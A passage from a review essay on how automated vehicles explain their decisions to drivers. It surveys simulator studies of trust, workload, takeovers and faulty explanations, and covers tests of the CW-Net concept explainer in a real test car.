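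Following an explanation takes attention, but the experiments differ on how much. Du and colleagues found no significant difference in mental workload between their four drives. The average rating was only 3.5 on a scale from 0 to 20, which is unsurprising because participants did not have to do anything in the car. Such an easy task leaves little chance of detecting overload.

Avetisyan and colleagues found that people who received the middle level of explanation, which told them what the car had detected and what it meant, reported higher workload than those who received no explanation or only the name of the object. The difference came mainly from the groups that read the text without hearing it. The middle level also produced the highest trust. Avetisyan and colleagues suggest that the effort of interpreting the explanation increased people's trust. But this is hard to reconcile with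 the results for the longest explanations, which contained all of the middle level's text and did not significantly raise workload. Both effects were small, with the level of explanation accounting for less than 3% of the variation in either trust or workload.

The mental effort needed to use information can depend on where it appears. In a 2020 experiment that Jansen and colleagues cite, Colley and colleagues displayed pedestrians' predicted intentions either over the pedestrians on a simulated windscreen or on a tablet. The windscreen version demanded less mental effort, perhaps because people did not have to match a symbol on the tablet to a person on the road. It also keeps people's eyes on the road. A marker on the windscreen could still draw attention away from an unmarked hazard, but detecting that would require a different experiment.

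Speech leaves the eyes free, but people do not always like it. Avetisyan and colleagues found that people were more satisfied with text alone for the two shorter kinds of explanation and with text plus speech for the longest. *Incorporating Explanations into Human-Machine Interfaces for Trust and Situation Awareness* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel, 2024) reviews other comparisons. In a virtual driving experiment by Schneider and colleagues, people were dissatisfied with both text and sound, and found sound disturbing in the long run. In a simulator experiment by Faltaous and colleagues, a combination of sound, display and vibration worked well for highly urgent takeover requests. An annoying sound may be worthwhile when the driver has to act at once, but not for routine events such as slowing for a junction.

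The systematic review *Human-Centric explanations for users in automated Vehicles*, which covers 59 articles published up to April 2024, recommends combining senses only when each adds different information, and otherwise using a display alone. It also finds that explaining why the vehicle acts works better than describing what it does, and that explanations should come before the action, though it considers the best timing unsettled. These recommendations draw heavily on what people trust and accept. A display alone could be the worse choice for a driver who must keep watching the road, even if people prefer it.

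The main experiments on the content and timing of explanations did not track where people looked, so they provide no direct evidence on whether reading or hearing a correct explanation makes drivers slower to see a hazard. Koo and colleagues recorded driving and attitudes, Du and colleagues used only questionnaires, and Avetisyan and colleagues list eye-tracking as future work.

### Explanations generated by software

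In most of these experiments, people wrote the messages in advance, but a car on the road would have to generate its own. In *The value of real-time automated explanations in stochastic planning*, Goldman, Bustin and colleagues (2025) tested explanations computed from the reasoning of an AI planner that makes decisions under uncertainty. This is closer to real use because the message comes from the software that chooses the manoeuvre, not from a researcher who already knows what will happen.

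Goldman and colleagues showed simulated drives to 800 people online. The comparison group saw a moving display of the drive without explanations. People who also received explanations reported significantly less misunderstanding. Trust rose significantly only in a narrower group, which included people over 60 who had used driver-assistance features and did not already distrust them. Because that group is so specific, the trust result needs to be replicated before anyone designs a display around it. The finding about misunderstanding is broader, but both findings rely on self-reports.

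Language models could produce more varied explanations and answer questions, but experiments on them have mostly tested their answers rather than people's driving. In a test much like their Video-LLaVA one, Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel used the related model LLaVA on five recorded traffic scenes and got similar results. They then asked people to judge the answers. Based on interviews and observations in instrumented vehicles, Rakotonirainy and colleagues propose using language models to adapt explanations to the driver's expertise and the urgency of the situation. It is still unknown whether drivers take over better with a correct explanation from a language model than without one.

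Many of these experiments are small, so combining their results would help. The closest meta-analysis, *How Does the Anthropomorphism of Automated Vehicles Shape Human Trust?*, pools 66 articles with 5,903 participants, but it is about how human-like features such as voices affect trust. Pooling takeover results would be harder because few explanation studies report them.

### Takeovers

Setting trust beside driving shows how one-sided the evidence is:

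| Experiment | Driving | Awareness or understanding | Trust or acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koo and colleagues | One of six measures differed | Not measured | Higher with a reason |
| Du and colleagues | Not measured | Not measured | Higher only when the explanation came first |
| Avetisyan and colleagues | Not measured | Higher test scores | Higher only with the middle level |
| Jansen and colleagues | Not measured | Higher self-ratings in one of two studies | No significant change |
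| Goldman and colleagues | None reported | Less self-reported misunderstanding | Higher only in a subgroup |

Experiments on takeovers come closer to measuring safety, but many of these also measure only preferences. *Why Do I Have to Take Over Control?* (Wiehr, Hirsch and colleagues, 2021) found that 23 people in a simulator preferred advance notice and a spoken explanation to a conventional handover. Avetisyan and colleagues describe a later experiment by Du and colleagues on Level 3 takeovers, in which people found alerts easier to use and more useful when the alerts included what the car would do next. Avetisyan and colleagues infer that this could improve takeovers, but note the lack of direct evidence that such information improves joint performance.

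Stronger evidence comes from displays that show the driver how certain the system is without giving a reason. In an experiment cited by Jansen and colleagues, Beller and colleagues showed drivers a simple face-like symbol when the automation was uncertain. The drivers were busy with other tasks and had to step in when the automation failed. With the symbol, they had a longer time to collision (the time left before the car would hit something if nothing changed), better situation awareness, and a better idea of when the system might fail.

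This is a real gain in safety margin, but it came from a warning to pay attention, not an explanation of the car's decision. The result fits what Mercado and colleagues found about uncertainty displays outside driving.

Uncertainty displays also have drawbacks. In a simulator study by Kunze and colleagues, people adjusted their behaviour to the displayed level of uncertainty and gained situation awareness, but the visual display significantly increased their workload and interfered with their other tasks. In a later experiment, the researchers tried a light strip and a vibrating seat instead. Peintner and colleagues, also cited by Jansen and colleagues, displayed the car's confidence about pedestrian crossings as a bar or a percentage. People trusted the car less and took longer to interact with it than when they saw no confidence value. Lower trust is appropriate when the car's predictions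 really are uncertain, but the extra time could matter in an emergency.

Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Actual Achieved Gain and Optimal Perceived Gain*, provide an estimate of how much time people need to make use of what the car tells them. Their experiments used spoken suggestions, such as a suggestion to avoid a collision, and not explanations. Zhang and colleagues first asked 315 people to rate the gain or loss they saw in different choices. They then calculated the value of a driver's choice *D* as

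$$V(D) = p\,G_D + (1-p)\,\bar{G}_D$$

where *p* is the accuracy of the car's suggestions, *G* is the perceived gain from the choice if the suggestion is right and *Ḡ* is the gain if the car should have suggested the opposite. The best choice is the one with the highest value. If *p* is high, it usually pays to follow the suggestion, and if *p* is low, it may pay to ignore it.

Zhang and colleagues then tested 54 people in each of two simulator experiments. With more than 3.5 seconds to decide, people made close to the best choices. With less time, they tended to make the cautious choice, such as avoiding a collision, whatever the car suggested. An explanation that leaves the driver less than 3.5 seconds to decide may therefore have little influence, even if the driver hears every word. The threshold probably depends on the situation, and drivers could take longer to weigh a reason than a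 simple suggestion.

Many takeovers finish before then. The systematic review *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* reports that mean takeover times across 520 cases in the research literature averaged 2.72 seconds and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. A short alert can start a takeover of average length, but the driver would have control before a spoken sentence of explanation ended. Simulator experiments therefore support giving reasons early, during ordinary driving, more than adding them to an urgent takeover request.

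### What simulators leave out

Participants in a simulator know that a crash can't hurt them. Koo and colleagues could not reproduce the feeling of sudden deceleration in their simulator, so they played a braking sound and made the brake pedal push back. On a real road, a driver who felt the car brake hard might grab the wheel before hearing any explanation. Video experiments are even less like real driving, since watching a car stop requires no action, but researchers still use them to study takeovers. For example, in *The role of take-over cue informativity in interrupted take-over requests* (Berger, Damm and colleagues, 2026), 47 people responded to cues while watching videos of a road.

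Short sessions also keep people unusually alert. In Du and colleagues' experiment, something unexpected happened every one or two minutes, and no drive lasted longer than eight minutes. A supervising driver on a motorway may not need to intervene for hours, which is far longer than Bainbridge thought anyone could watch attentively. Explanations might help more on a long drive, by drawing the driver's attention back to the road, or the driver might stop noticing them.

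A driver who has heard "Obstacle ahead" hundreds of times over several months may have learned to understand it instantly, to ignore it, or to treat its absence as a sign that the road is clear. A single laboratory session can't show which of these would happen, or whether a person who found explanations helpful on the first day would have switched them off by the second week.

The participants' ages are another limitation. Koo and colleagues' participants were students with an average age of 21, and Du and colleagues' had an average age of 27. Older drivers may need more time to process a message, and Goldman and colleagues' results suggest that age and experience with driver assistance also affect how people respond. Takeover times also vary with the setting. The same review that gives an average of 2.72 seconds gives an average of 1.14 seconds when calculated from 1,143 takeovers reported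 by four manufacturers. The drivers and situations differ too much for the gap to measure simulator error, but it is a reason not to apply laboratory times directly to cars in use.

A small experiment can easily miss rare harm. Du and colleagues' participants each received an explanation in nine events, for 288 events in total. If an experiment of that size allowed people to intervene and nobody reacted dangerously to an explanation, the true rate of dangerous reactions could still be as high as about 1%, assuming the events were independent. Ruling out a rate of one in 200 would take about 600 such events with no dangerous reactions, and ruling out one in 10,000 would take about 30,000. These numbers would be higher in practice because the same person's reactions tend to be similar.

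## Experiments with wrong, vague or reassuring explanations

Software on the road will sometimes give faulty explanations, so a few researchers have built faults into theirs to see how people respond. Explanations can go wrong in three ways, and people in the car can notice some of these more easily than others. Suppose a car stops because its software has detected a pedestrian at a crossing:

| Fault | Example | How someone in the car could notice |
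|---|---|---|
| False about the road | "Stopping for cyclist" | By looking at the crossing |
| False about the software | "Stopping for red light", when the light is red but the software missed it | Usually impossible, unless the car visibly does something else |
| True but too vague to act on | "Stopping for road user" | The vagueness is obvious, but a mistake behind it may not be |

The label in the traffic-cone incident was wrong about the road but accurate about the software. When an explanation is right about the road but wrong about the software, it looks correct to everyone in the car.

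### Wrong explanations of good driving

The largest experiment with deliberate errors is *What Did My Car Say?*, by Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues. They showed 232 people in the United States videos of a simulated automated car in situations such as a pedestrian jumping into the road or a tyre going flat. Each video lasted 10 to 30 seconds and came in three versions. The driving was identical in all three, but the explanation, which appeared on the dashboard and in synthetic speech, changed:

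- accurate: "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road."
- wrong reason: "Braking, a cyclist is crossing the road."
- wrong action and wrong reason: "Merging right, a cyclist is crossing the road."

Each person watched all three versions of nine randomly chosen scenarios. Kaufman and colleagues later discarded three of the 27 scenarios because the car had driven imperfectly, for instance by speeding. In the other 24, the car always drove correctly and lawfully.

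| Average response | Accurate | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort relying on the car (0–10) | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Would rely on the car instead of taking control | 37% | 24% | 16% |
| Satisfaction with the explanation (0–10) | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Confidence in the car's driving (0–10) | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |

A wrong reason halved people's satisfaction with the explanation. It also lowered their confidence in the car's driving by about 1.5 points, although they had watched the same driving. Every difference between versions was statistically significant.

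Some of the wrongly stated actions would have caused a crash if the car had carried them out. These errors lowered satisfaction and confidence by about another half point each. Comfort fell by 0.38 points, but that could have been due to chance, and people's choice between relying on the car and taking control did not change significantly. Kaufman and colleagues suggest that so few people were still willing to rely on the car that the number could hardly fall further.

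People were less comfortable, less confident and less willing to rely on the car in scenarios they considered more dangerous, whatever the explanation. They were more willing to rely on it in scenarios they considered harder to drive, perhaps because they doubted that they could do better. A wrong reason reduced people's comfort and confidence less in the more dangerous scenarios, but reduced their comfort more in the harder ones. These opposite patterns are hard to interpret because people tended to rate the same scenarios as both dangerous and difficult (a correlation of 0.69).

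The experiment probably exaggerates how much people would react on the road, because seeing the same drive with three explanations makes a wrong one easy to spot. The participants were also young, averaging 23.6 years old. Kaufman and colleagues recommend that cars give explanations only when designers are confident of their accuracy, but the experiment can't show whether a wrong explanation is worse than none, because every video had an explanation.

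### When an error should lower trust

Kaufman and colleagues were surprised that wrong explanations made people think less of the driving. But if the explanation faithfully reports how the software classified the object, someone who hears "cyclist" while looking at a pedestrian has learned, like the safety driver in the traffic-cone incident, that the software can confuse the two. It would then be sensible to lose some confidence, even though the car stopped correctly this time.

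If a separate model generates the explanation, the driving software may have recognised the pedestrian even though the explanation was poor. The driver would then be losing trust in a competent car because of a poor explanation, and might take over unnecessarily. The display would not show whether the fault was in the explanation or the driving software. Kaufman and colleagues suggest separate indicators for the quality of the explanations and of the driving, but acknowledge that these could mislead people if the two systems are connected.

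People easily catch blatant errors when they have time. Atakishiyev and colleagues asked 20 people to judge LLaVA's answers. The participants correctly rejected its answers to trick questions in 97 of 100 judgements, but accepted its answers to ordinary questions in only 78. Seventeen said that incorrect answers would affect how safe they felt. They answered an online questionnaire that told them what the car was doing, so a driver on a busy road would probably catch fewer errors.

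### What vague wording hides

A manufacturer could avoid visible mistakes by making explanations less specific. Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2025) tested this in *A transparency paradox?* with 39 people in a virtual-reality simulator at the University of Oxford. Each person rode as a passenger in a Level 4 car on three drives, each lasting roughly four to five and a half minutes. They heard spoken explanations and pressed a button whenever the car's decisions or explanations made them feel confused, anxious or unsafe.

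On one drive, the explanations were vague. They used "traffic sign" for every traffic light, without giving its colour, "road users" for pedestrians, and "vehicle" for everything else that moved. The other two drives had specific explanations, of which one in 22 was wrong on one drive and 12 in 24 on the other. The errors, which included calling a car a van and describing a green light as switched off, did not affect the driving.

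| Average result | Vague | Specific, few errors | Specific, many errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived safety (7-point scale) | 4.89 | 4.93 | 3.86 |
| Anxiety (7-point scale) | 2.81 | 2.79 | 3.93 |
| Urge to take over (7-point scale) | 2.79 | 3.31 | 3.87 |
| Button presses | 2.26 | 1.64 | 4.90 |
| Button presses per minute | 0.41 | 0.38 | 1.07 |

Omeiza and colleagues expected participants to feel safest with vague explanations, but participants felt no safer with these than with specific explanations that were nearly always right. They also pressed the button about equally often with both kinds, after adjusting for the length of the drives. Specific explanations with many errors made participants more anxious than either of the other two kinds. Participants' urge to take over was significantly stronger with these error-filled explanations than with vague ones, but not significantly stronger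 than with specific explanations that had few errors.

The experiment doesn't establish how well vague wording hides mistakes, because Omeiza and colleagues edited the vague explanations so that no mistake showed. In a real car, the same wording rules would hide some errors and expose others. A car mistaken for a van would still be called a "vehicle", so nobody would notice. But if the software mistook a pedestrian for a cyclist, the voice would announce a "vehicle" where the passenger could see a person. If the software missed an object altogether, neither vague nor specific wording would reveal the error unless the driver noticed that the car hadn't mentioned the object.

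Vague wording can hide important information. "Moving because of traffic sign" would be true at a junction whether the software had seen a green light or mistaken a red one for green. A supervising driver needs to know the colour, though a passenger may not care.

One participant felt less anxious on the vague drive because words like "vehicle" were always correct and made the car seem to understand its surroundings better. If the software behind those words is poor, the participant was over-trusting the car. *Explanations considered harmful* (Cabitza, Fregosi and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment by Eiband and colleagues in which explanations with no relevant information produced about as much trust as real ones.

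Visible errors had the opposite effect on some passengers. One wanted to look at the buildings during the drive with many errors but kept watching the road to check that the car was making the right decisions. Another wanted more control at traffic lights after hearing the car misread them, which is close to what Lee and See call specificity, or trust in particular functions. Being this watchful is unpleasant for a passenger in a Level 4 car, but a supervising driver is supposed to do it.

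The eye-tracking data partly fit this account. Omeiza and colleagues compared where passengers looked with where an attentive researcher had looked on the same drive. On average, passengers' gaze was closest to the researcher's on the drive with many errors and furthest from it on the drive with few. But the evidence that errors kept eyes on the road is weak, because the comparison relies on one person's gaze and the routes differed. Passengers also looked far from the researcher's focus more often on the drive with many errors.

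### Good advice with bad reasons

Cabitza and colleagues studied misleading explanations outside driving. They gave 22 master's students 19 logic puzzles and had them decide whether to follow the advice of a simulated chatbot, which gave an answer and a reason for each puzzle. The chatbot answered 13 puzzles correctly but gave misleading reasons for six of them. In one, it correctly picked "flowers" as the odd word out but gave as its reason that the other words were colours, although they were names of flowers.

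Students were significantly less accurate when a correct answer came with a misleading reason than with a sound one. The effect was large, and larger still for weaker students. The puzzles with misleading reasons were the easier ones, so difficulty can't explain the result. Students' confidence in their answers did not fall significantly, which Cabitza and colleagues take as a sign that the students hadn't noticed anything wrong with the reasons.

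That interpretation is doubtful. The chatbot's answers to these puzzles were correct, so a student who accepted one would have got the puzzle right. Students who made mistakes must have rejected the advice or never used it, possibly because the chatbot's reason looked suspicious. The study also had so few students that it could have missed a modest fall in confidence.

The result suggests that a bad reason can lead people to reject a good decision. In a car, that would mean braking or steering when the car's plan was safe. The size of the effect doesn't carry over to driving, because the students had to answer every puzzle, while a driver can let the car continue. The students also had no road to watch, whereas a driver can often see what the car is about to do.

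Cabitza and colleagues recommend that software withhold its explanation when it is not confident in its advice. This would remove some misleading explanations, but a supervising driver would then get no explanation when the car was most likely to be wrong. Unless the display showed why it was blank, the driver might assume there was nothing to report.

### Errors that nobody notices

*Fool Me Once?* (2024), another experiment outside driving, found that correct explanations also misled people into agreeing with an AI system when its conclusion was wrong. Explanations in words led people to rely too much on the system, while explanations that combined words with heat maps were the most useful.

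A car's display could have this effect even if everything it shows is true. Suppose it reads "Passing cyclist" while the planned path leaves the cyclist far too little room. A driver who checks the label against the road will see a cyclist and may stop checking before noticing that the gap is too small.

More detail can increase the harm from an unreliable system. Taylor, Wang and Jeon (2023), in *Reliable and transparent in-vehicle agents lead to higher behavioral trust*, cite an experiment by Entin and Entin in which people identified targets with a computer's help. Extra information about how the computer worked led to the best performance when the computer was reliable and the worst when it was not. They also cite contrasting work by Seong and Bisantz, in which extra information made up for some of the harm from an unreliable system.

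People need to find out that they were misled before they correct their trust. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people relied heavily on a language model's advice from the start, and relied on it less only after they saw evidence that it was inaccurate. One assistant in the experiment was always wrong, and the results suggest that even such an assistant can sway people who don't get prompt feedback.

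Drivers can easily notice some wrong explanations, such as a pedestrian labelled "cyclist", but not others. Suppose a car stops for a pedestrian at a red light that its software never detected, and the driver hears "Stopping for red light." The explanation looks correct, so the driver trusts the car more at the next red light, where there may be no pedestrian to make it stop. Only tests on the software can reveal how often stated reasons are false in this way.

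Rare errors present a similar problem. Li (2025), in *Effect of Reliability, Its Framing, and Error Bias on Trust*, compared automated driving systems that were 100%, 75% and 50% reliable in a simulator. Higher reliability increased trust but reduced situation awareness. The study varied the reliability of the driving system rather than of its explanations, but explanations that are nearly always right could have the same effect. Drivers may have stopped checking by the time an explanation gives false reassurance. In the break-even calculation, that would lower the rate at which drivers catch dangerous plans despite the reassurance.

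### Experiments in which drivers could take over

Most of this evidence comes from people who could not control the car:

| Experiment | People | Measurements | Could they take over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *What Did My Car Say?* | 232 | Ratings and stated preference for control | No |
| Atakishiyev and colleagues | 20 | Judgements of answers and stated feelings | No |
| Omeiza and colleagues | 39 | Ratings, button presses and gaze | No |
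| Cabitza and colleagues | 22 | Puzzle answers and confidence | Not a driving task |
| Taylor and colleagues | 30 | Takeover time and response to requests | Yes |
| Wang and colleagues | 48 | Takeover performance, awareness and trust | Yes |

Among the studies without takeovers, the button presses in Omeiza and colleagues' experiment come closest to interventions. Passengers pressed the button to report unease while the car was driving safely, so grabbing the wheel instead would have been needless every time. But pressing a button carries no risk, and passengers who pressed it might not have grabbed a real steering wheel.

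Taylor and colleagues did let their 30 participants take over from a simulated Level 3 car. A voice assistant gave them information about the driving situation that was either always accurate or only 67% accurate. Drivers with the inaccurate assistant took longer to take over. They also complied with fewer takeover requests when the assistant gave its reasons only on demand. So wrong information can change what drivers do as well as how they feel, possibly because they learn to doubt an assistant whose takeover requests they later need to follow. However, a slower takeover is not always worse, since drivers may spend some of the extra time checking the road.

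None of these experiments gave drivers a fluent, confident and false reason for a dangerous manoeuvre and then recorded whether they braked. *From Awareness to Intent* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) came closest by studying silent failures, in which a Level 2 car misses a hazard and gives no warning. Its 48 drivers faced six kinds of hazard, including a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked car. Some drivers saw boxes on the windscreen around the objects the car had detected, some saw a green line showing the car's planned path for the next three to five seconds, and others saw both or neither.

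When the simulated car failed, the display showed the pedestrian without a box, or showed the green line running straight through the place where the pedestrian was walking. This accurately reflected the software's error, and a driver looking through the windscreen could see the mismatch with the road without reading anything. Wang and colleagues' analysis suggests that the displays improved takeovers by raising situation awareness. The boxes raised it the most, while showing the car's intended path increased trust the most. Each display was tested with only about 12 drivers, if the groups were equal in size, so the result needs repeating.

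## Tests of explanations in real cars

In a real car, the reason for a sudden stop isn't scripted, so the explanation has to come from the driving software and can contain mistakes. Kenny and colleagues, a team from MIT and Motional, tested CW-Net, the system behind the traffic-cone incident, under these conditions. They posted a preprint in November 2024 and published the finished study in *Nature* in September 2026. The two versions report different online experiments, so their figures are not interchangeable.

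### How CW-Net produces a label

CW-Net, short for concept-wrapper network, fits onto a planner that has already learned to drive. The planner in the preprint learned from 80 hours of expert human driving. It never receives the camera images themselves. Other software first turns the sensor data into a description of the car, the other road users, the map and the route. The planner then chooses a trajectory in four steps:

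1. One network proposes candidate trajectories, τ₁ to τₖ, and another condenses the scene into a list of numbers, *h*.
2. An encoder, *E*, combines *h* with each candidate and produces a new list of numbers, *zᵢ*, for that candidate.
3. A final layer turns each *zᵢ* into a single score, called a reward, which is higher the more the candidate resembles human driving.
4. The planner outputs the candidate with the highest reward.

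The numbers in *zᵢ* have no names, so an engineer who inspects them learns very little about why one candidate beat another. CW-Net replaces the final layer with two new ones. A classifier, *C*, turns *zᵢ* into a probability for each of several named concepts, such as "Approaching stopped vehicle" or "Close to cyclist". A new reward layer, *R′*, computes the reward from those probabilities and nothing else. The planner's choice is then

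$$\hat{\tau} = \tau_{\hat{\imath}}, \qquad \hat{\imath} = \arg\max_{i \in \{1,\dots,k\}} R'\big(C(E(h,\tau_i))\big)$$

The "arg max" selects the candidate with the highest reward, and the dashboard displays that candidate's concept probabilities as percentages. Kenny and colleagues call the explanation causally faithful because the reward layer receives only concept probabilities. When models explain themselves in free text, their explanations are not guaranteed to be causally faithful.

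Kenny and colleagues left the rest of the network unchanged and trained the two new layers together. They trained the classifier to match the labels on the training scenes and the reward layer to pick the same trajectory as the original planner. According to MIT News, the training set had 130 million labelled scenes.

The preprint reports that adding CW-Net's layers changed the planner's results by less than 1% on every measure of driving quality in nuPlan, a large benchmark in which a simulated car follows the planner's choices. These results are averages, so the planner could still choose differently with CW-Net than without it in a particular scene.

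The labels were much less accurate than the driving. In the preprint, the classifier had an average precision of 23% and an average recall of 77%. It recognised about three-quarters of the scenes that should have had a label, but the labels it assigned were usually wrong. If 50 of 1,000 scenes involved a stopped vehicle, a classifier with these averages would apply the label to about 167 scenes and be right in about 39 of them.

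MIT News describes the finished system's explanations as accurate. However, The Rundown's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* notes that the published study's supplementary results show classification errors. The driver saw percentages rather than a yes or no, which may make these errors less serious, but a 70% reading on the dashboard doesn't mean there is a 70% chance that the object is on the road.

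### Three cases on the test track

Kenny and colleagues installed CW-Net in a Motional test car and ran it on a closed course and a private lot. An experienced safety driver sat at the wheel, with an engineer and a researcher aboard. The driver drove manually between tests, switched on self-driving at the start of each one, and took over if the car did something unsafe. The dashboard showed the concept percentages and a map with the detected objects and the planned path in green.

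In the parked-car case, the car kept stopping shortly before a zone where passengers get in and out, and the driver assumed the zone was the reason. The display showed a high score for "Close to another vehicle", which pointed to some parked cars nearby. The driver took manual control, moved the car farther from them and switched self-driving back on. The score fell and the car drove off. Kenny and colleagues fitted a line to this score and the car's speed across all their tests, and the line also predicted when the car stopped and started in this case.

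That is decent evidence against the driver's first guess, but weaker evidence that closeness to the parked cars caused the stop, because moving the test car also changed its position relative to everything else. Moving the parked cars instead would have been a better test.

Kenny and colleagues ran a better-controlled test of the traffic-cone case. The car reliably stopped beside a cone, and the driver blamed the cone, but the score for "Approaching stopped vehicle" peaked shortly before each stop. When the team removed the cone and drove the same stretch again, the car stopped in the same place. They aligned the two runs in time and measured the distance between their curves, which was 1.12 for the concept score and 1.6 for speed, compared with an average of more than 200 for randomly chosen events. Across all the tests, the car tended to slow whenever the "Approaching stopped vehicle" score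 rose above 50%.

The car stopped even without the cone, so something else at that spot must have set off the response. This also ruled out the possibility that the software had mistaken the cone for a vehicle. Anyone who saw a cone on the road and "Approaching stopped vehicle" on the display would have drawn that conclusion and expected another stop at the next cone. The label cast doubt on the driver's explanation but did not supply the right one. Kenny and colleagues acknowledge that CW-Net can show that the planner is treating a scene like those labelled "Approaching stopped vehicle" in its training data, but not what about the scene causes this.

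The cyclist case matters most for safety. The team tested the car with a cyclist who crossed its path, swayed or stood still, and the car stopped safely every time. The driver had instructions to switch on self-driving at whatever speed felt safe, and at first did so while the car was already moving, far from the cyclist. The score for "Close to cyclist" stayed below 1% throughout these tests. The driver gradually noticed this and became more cautious, starting the later tests closer to the cyclist but from a standstill.

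A later analysis showed that the driver was right to be careful. The car's perception software had detected the cyclist, but the planner had no suitable inputs for cyclists and had chosen paths that would have hit the person. A separate rule-based system overrode the planner and stopped the car each time. Without the display, the repeated successful stops would have given the driver good reason to trust the planner near cyclists.

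This is the only change in someone's driving that Kenny and colleagues report from the car itself. It also left more room for error, since halving a car's speed cuts its braking distance to about a quarter. But the evidence comes from one driver over repeated runs, with no comparison driver who lacked the display. The driver might also have grown more careful for other reasons after several drives towards a cyclist.

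### What "faithful" covers

CW-Net's explanations are faithful to the planner, but the planner is only one of the parts that can stop the car. In the cyclist case, the car braked because of a backup system that CW-Net does not cover, and no concept on the display corresponded to it. This contradicts the strongest version of the claim, which appears in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (Tomov, 2026). Tomov, a Motional engineer and one of the study's senior authors, writes that if the car brakes, a concept triggered the braking and the car can name it.

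The parked-car case is another exception, because the label had no part in the decision. For that test, Kenny and colleagues used a variant of CW-Net whose concept classifier runs alongside the planner and does not rank the trajectories. The label may still have been informative, since it drew on the planner's internal state.

| Case | Score on the display | Did the score help rank the paths? | Did it match the road? | What it left out |
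|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parked cars | High for "Close to another vehicle" | No | Yes | Whether closeness caused the stop |
| Traffic cone | High for "Approaching stopped vehicle" | Yes | No, there was no stopped vehicle | What at that spot set it off |
| Cyclist | Below 1% for "Close to cyclist" | Yes | No, there was a cyclist | The backup system that braked |

Even when the concepts do rank the trajectories, a driver can easily misread which of them mattered. The planner picks a path by comparing candidates, but the dashboard shows the scores of the winner only. Suppose, for illustration, that the reward is twice the "stopped vehicle" score plus the "close to another vehicle" score:

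| Candidate | "Approaching stopped vehicle" | "Close to another vehicle" | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 60% | 90% | 2.1 |
| Drive on | 10% | 90% | 1.1 |

The car stops, and the largest number on the display is 90% for "Close to another vehicle". That score adds 0.9 to both rewards, so it can't have affected the choice, which depended entirely on the "stopped vehicle" score. A display that showed how the scores differed between the chosen action and the next-best one would better explain the choice, but would be harder to read at a glance.

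Training rewarded the classifier for matching the labels and, through the reward layer, for reproducing the original planner's choices. A score could therefore also carry information that helps the planner choose but has little to do with the score's name. This could explain the low precision, although rare situations or a weak classifier could also cause it. The architecture guarantees that the planner uses a number called "Approaching stopped vehicle", but researchers have to test whether that number represents stopped vehicles.

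A low score is harder to interpret. Kenny and colleagues suggest in the preprint that training may have included too few cyclists, while their follow-up analysis traces the problem to missing inputs. A driver can't tell these causes apart from the score. A planner with a low cyclist score might also slow for cyclists through some other concept, and the driver would then be alarmed needlessly. If the planner has no usable information about cyclists, the score will stay low near every cyclist, so the driver can learn of the blind spot from it once but can't use it to tell which encounter is dangerous.

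### The online experiments

One driver's change of mind could have been chance, so Kenny and colleagues recreated the three cases online. In the preprint, 120 people followed the events from the driver's position. In a design partly like that of the simulator studies, one group received CW-Net's explanation and a comparison group received a generic one, so that both had something to read. Participants then rated how far they agreed with the driver's original, mistaken belief.

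Average agreement was 3.37 with CW-Net's explanation and 5.46 with the generic one. The difference is about 1.6 standard deviations, which is very large for an experiment of this kind. Agreement also varied almost twice as much among people who received CW-Net's explanation (a standard deviation of 1.63, against 0.89), so some people found it much more persuasive than others did.

The test was easy, though, because people who have just read "Approaching stopped vehicle" have an obvious reason to doubt that a cone made the car stop. Participants could also give up that wrong belief without acquiring a correct one. Someone who decided that the software had mistaken the cone for a vehicle would have scored well but still been wrong about how the car would respond to the next cone.

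The published study asked people to predict the car's behaviour, which is closer to what a supervising driver needs to do. According to The Rundown, one online experiment involved nine Motional experts and 30 nonexperts. Another, on situation awareness, analysed responses from 99 people after attention checks and compared concept explanations with information about speed and steering. That information is a tougher comparison than a generic message because it already helps people anticipate a car's movements. People predicted the car's behaviour better with the concepts, and in the 99-person experiment this was also true for surprising events. MIT News describes the improvement as significant.

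These experiments used real driving situations from the streets of Las Vegas, which answers one complaint about the staged track tests. The Rundown reports that a person drove the car manually while the team made the public-road recordings, though Tomov's account could give the impression that CW-Net was driving. The concepts can describe how the planner interpreted the scene in these recordings, but they did not cause the car's movements. The study therefore tested the link between label and movement on the track, where it had few cases, and tested people's predictions on recordings of a car driven by a human.

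### Uses for safety drivers and engineers

The cyclist case shows that a good stop does not prove the planner detected the reason for stopping. If the relevant score stays low during a manoeuvre that looks correct, the safety driver can slow down or take over earlier the next time. The same conclusion appears in MIT News. The driver can do this without knowing the full cause, which nobody knew in the track test until the later analysis.

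Inferring from a high score that the car is driving safely is riskier. A high score for "Close to cyclist" would show that the planner had registered something it associates with cyclists, not that it had left enough room. Given the low average precision in the preprint, the score might not even be good evidence that a cyclist was there. Drivers would avoid most of this risk if they treated the display only as a reason to take more care, though they would sometimes be needlessly cautious.

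Percentages also take time to interpret. The Rundown reports that CW-Net's project page, as of September 6, 2026, describes the system as a proof of concept, says drivers needed time to interpret the probabilities, and warns that a production display must avoid distraction. A driver can study numbers over several runs on a closed course with nothing else in the way, but not in traffic. In the parked-car case, the driver acted on a label immediately, but the car had already stopped. In the cyclist case, the benefit came on later runs, which fits Endsley's preference for explanations that build mental models.

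Engineers have an easier time than drivers because they can test a label by experiment. The team moved the car in response to the parked-car label and removed the cone in response to the stopped-vehicle label. The cyclist score was a reason to examine the planner's inputs. Lead author Eoin Kenny told MIT News that real-time data "lets you test the system during deployment". Each of these tests needed a second run under changed conditions, which someone driving to work can't arrange.

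Engineers can also use the concepts to trace problems back to the training data. If the car stops because the planner is treating an empty road like a scene with a stopped vehicle, engineers can sensibly start with the training scenes that carry that label. PW-Net, an earlier system by the same group, compared the current situation with specific stored examples. CW-Net uses general types instead, which makes it more robust, but it cannot show which example a scene resembles. Kenny and colleagues suggest combining the two. Tomov writes that the explanation of the phantom stops helped the researchers understand, predict and resolve them. Resolving them would make the car safer without any driver having to read a label in traffic.

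### How far the track tests go

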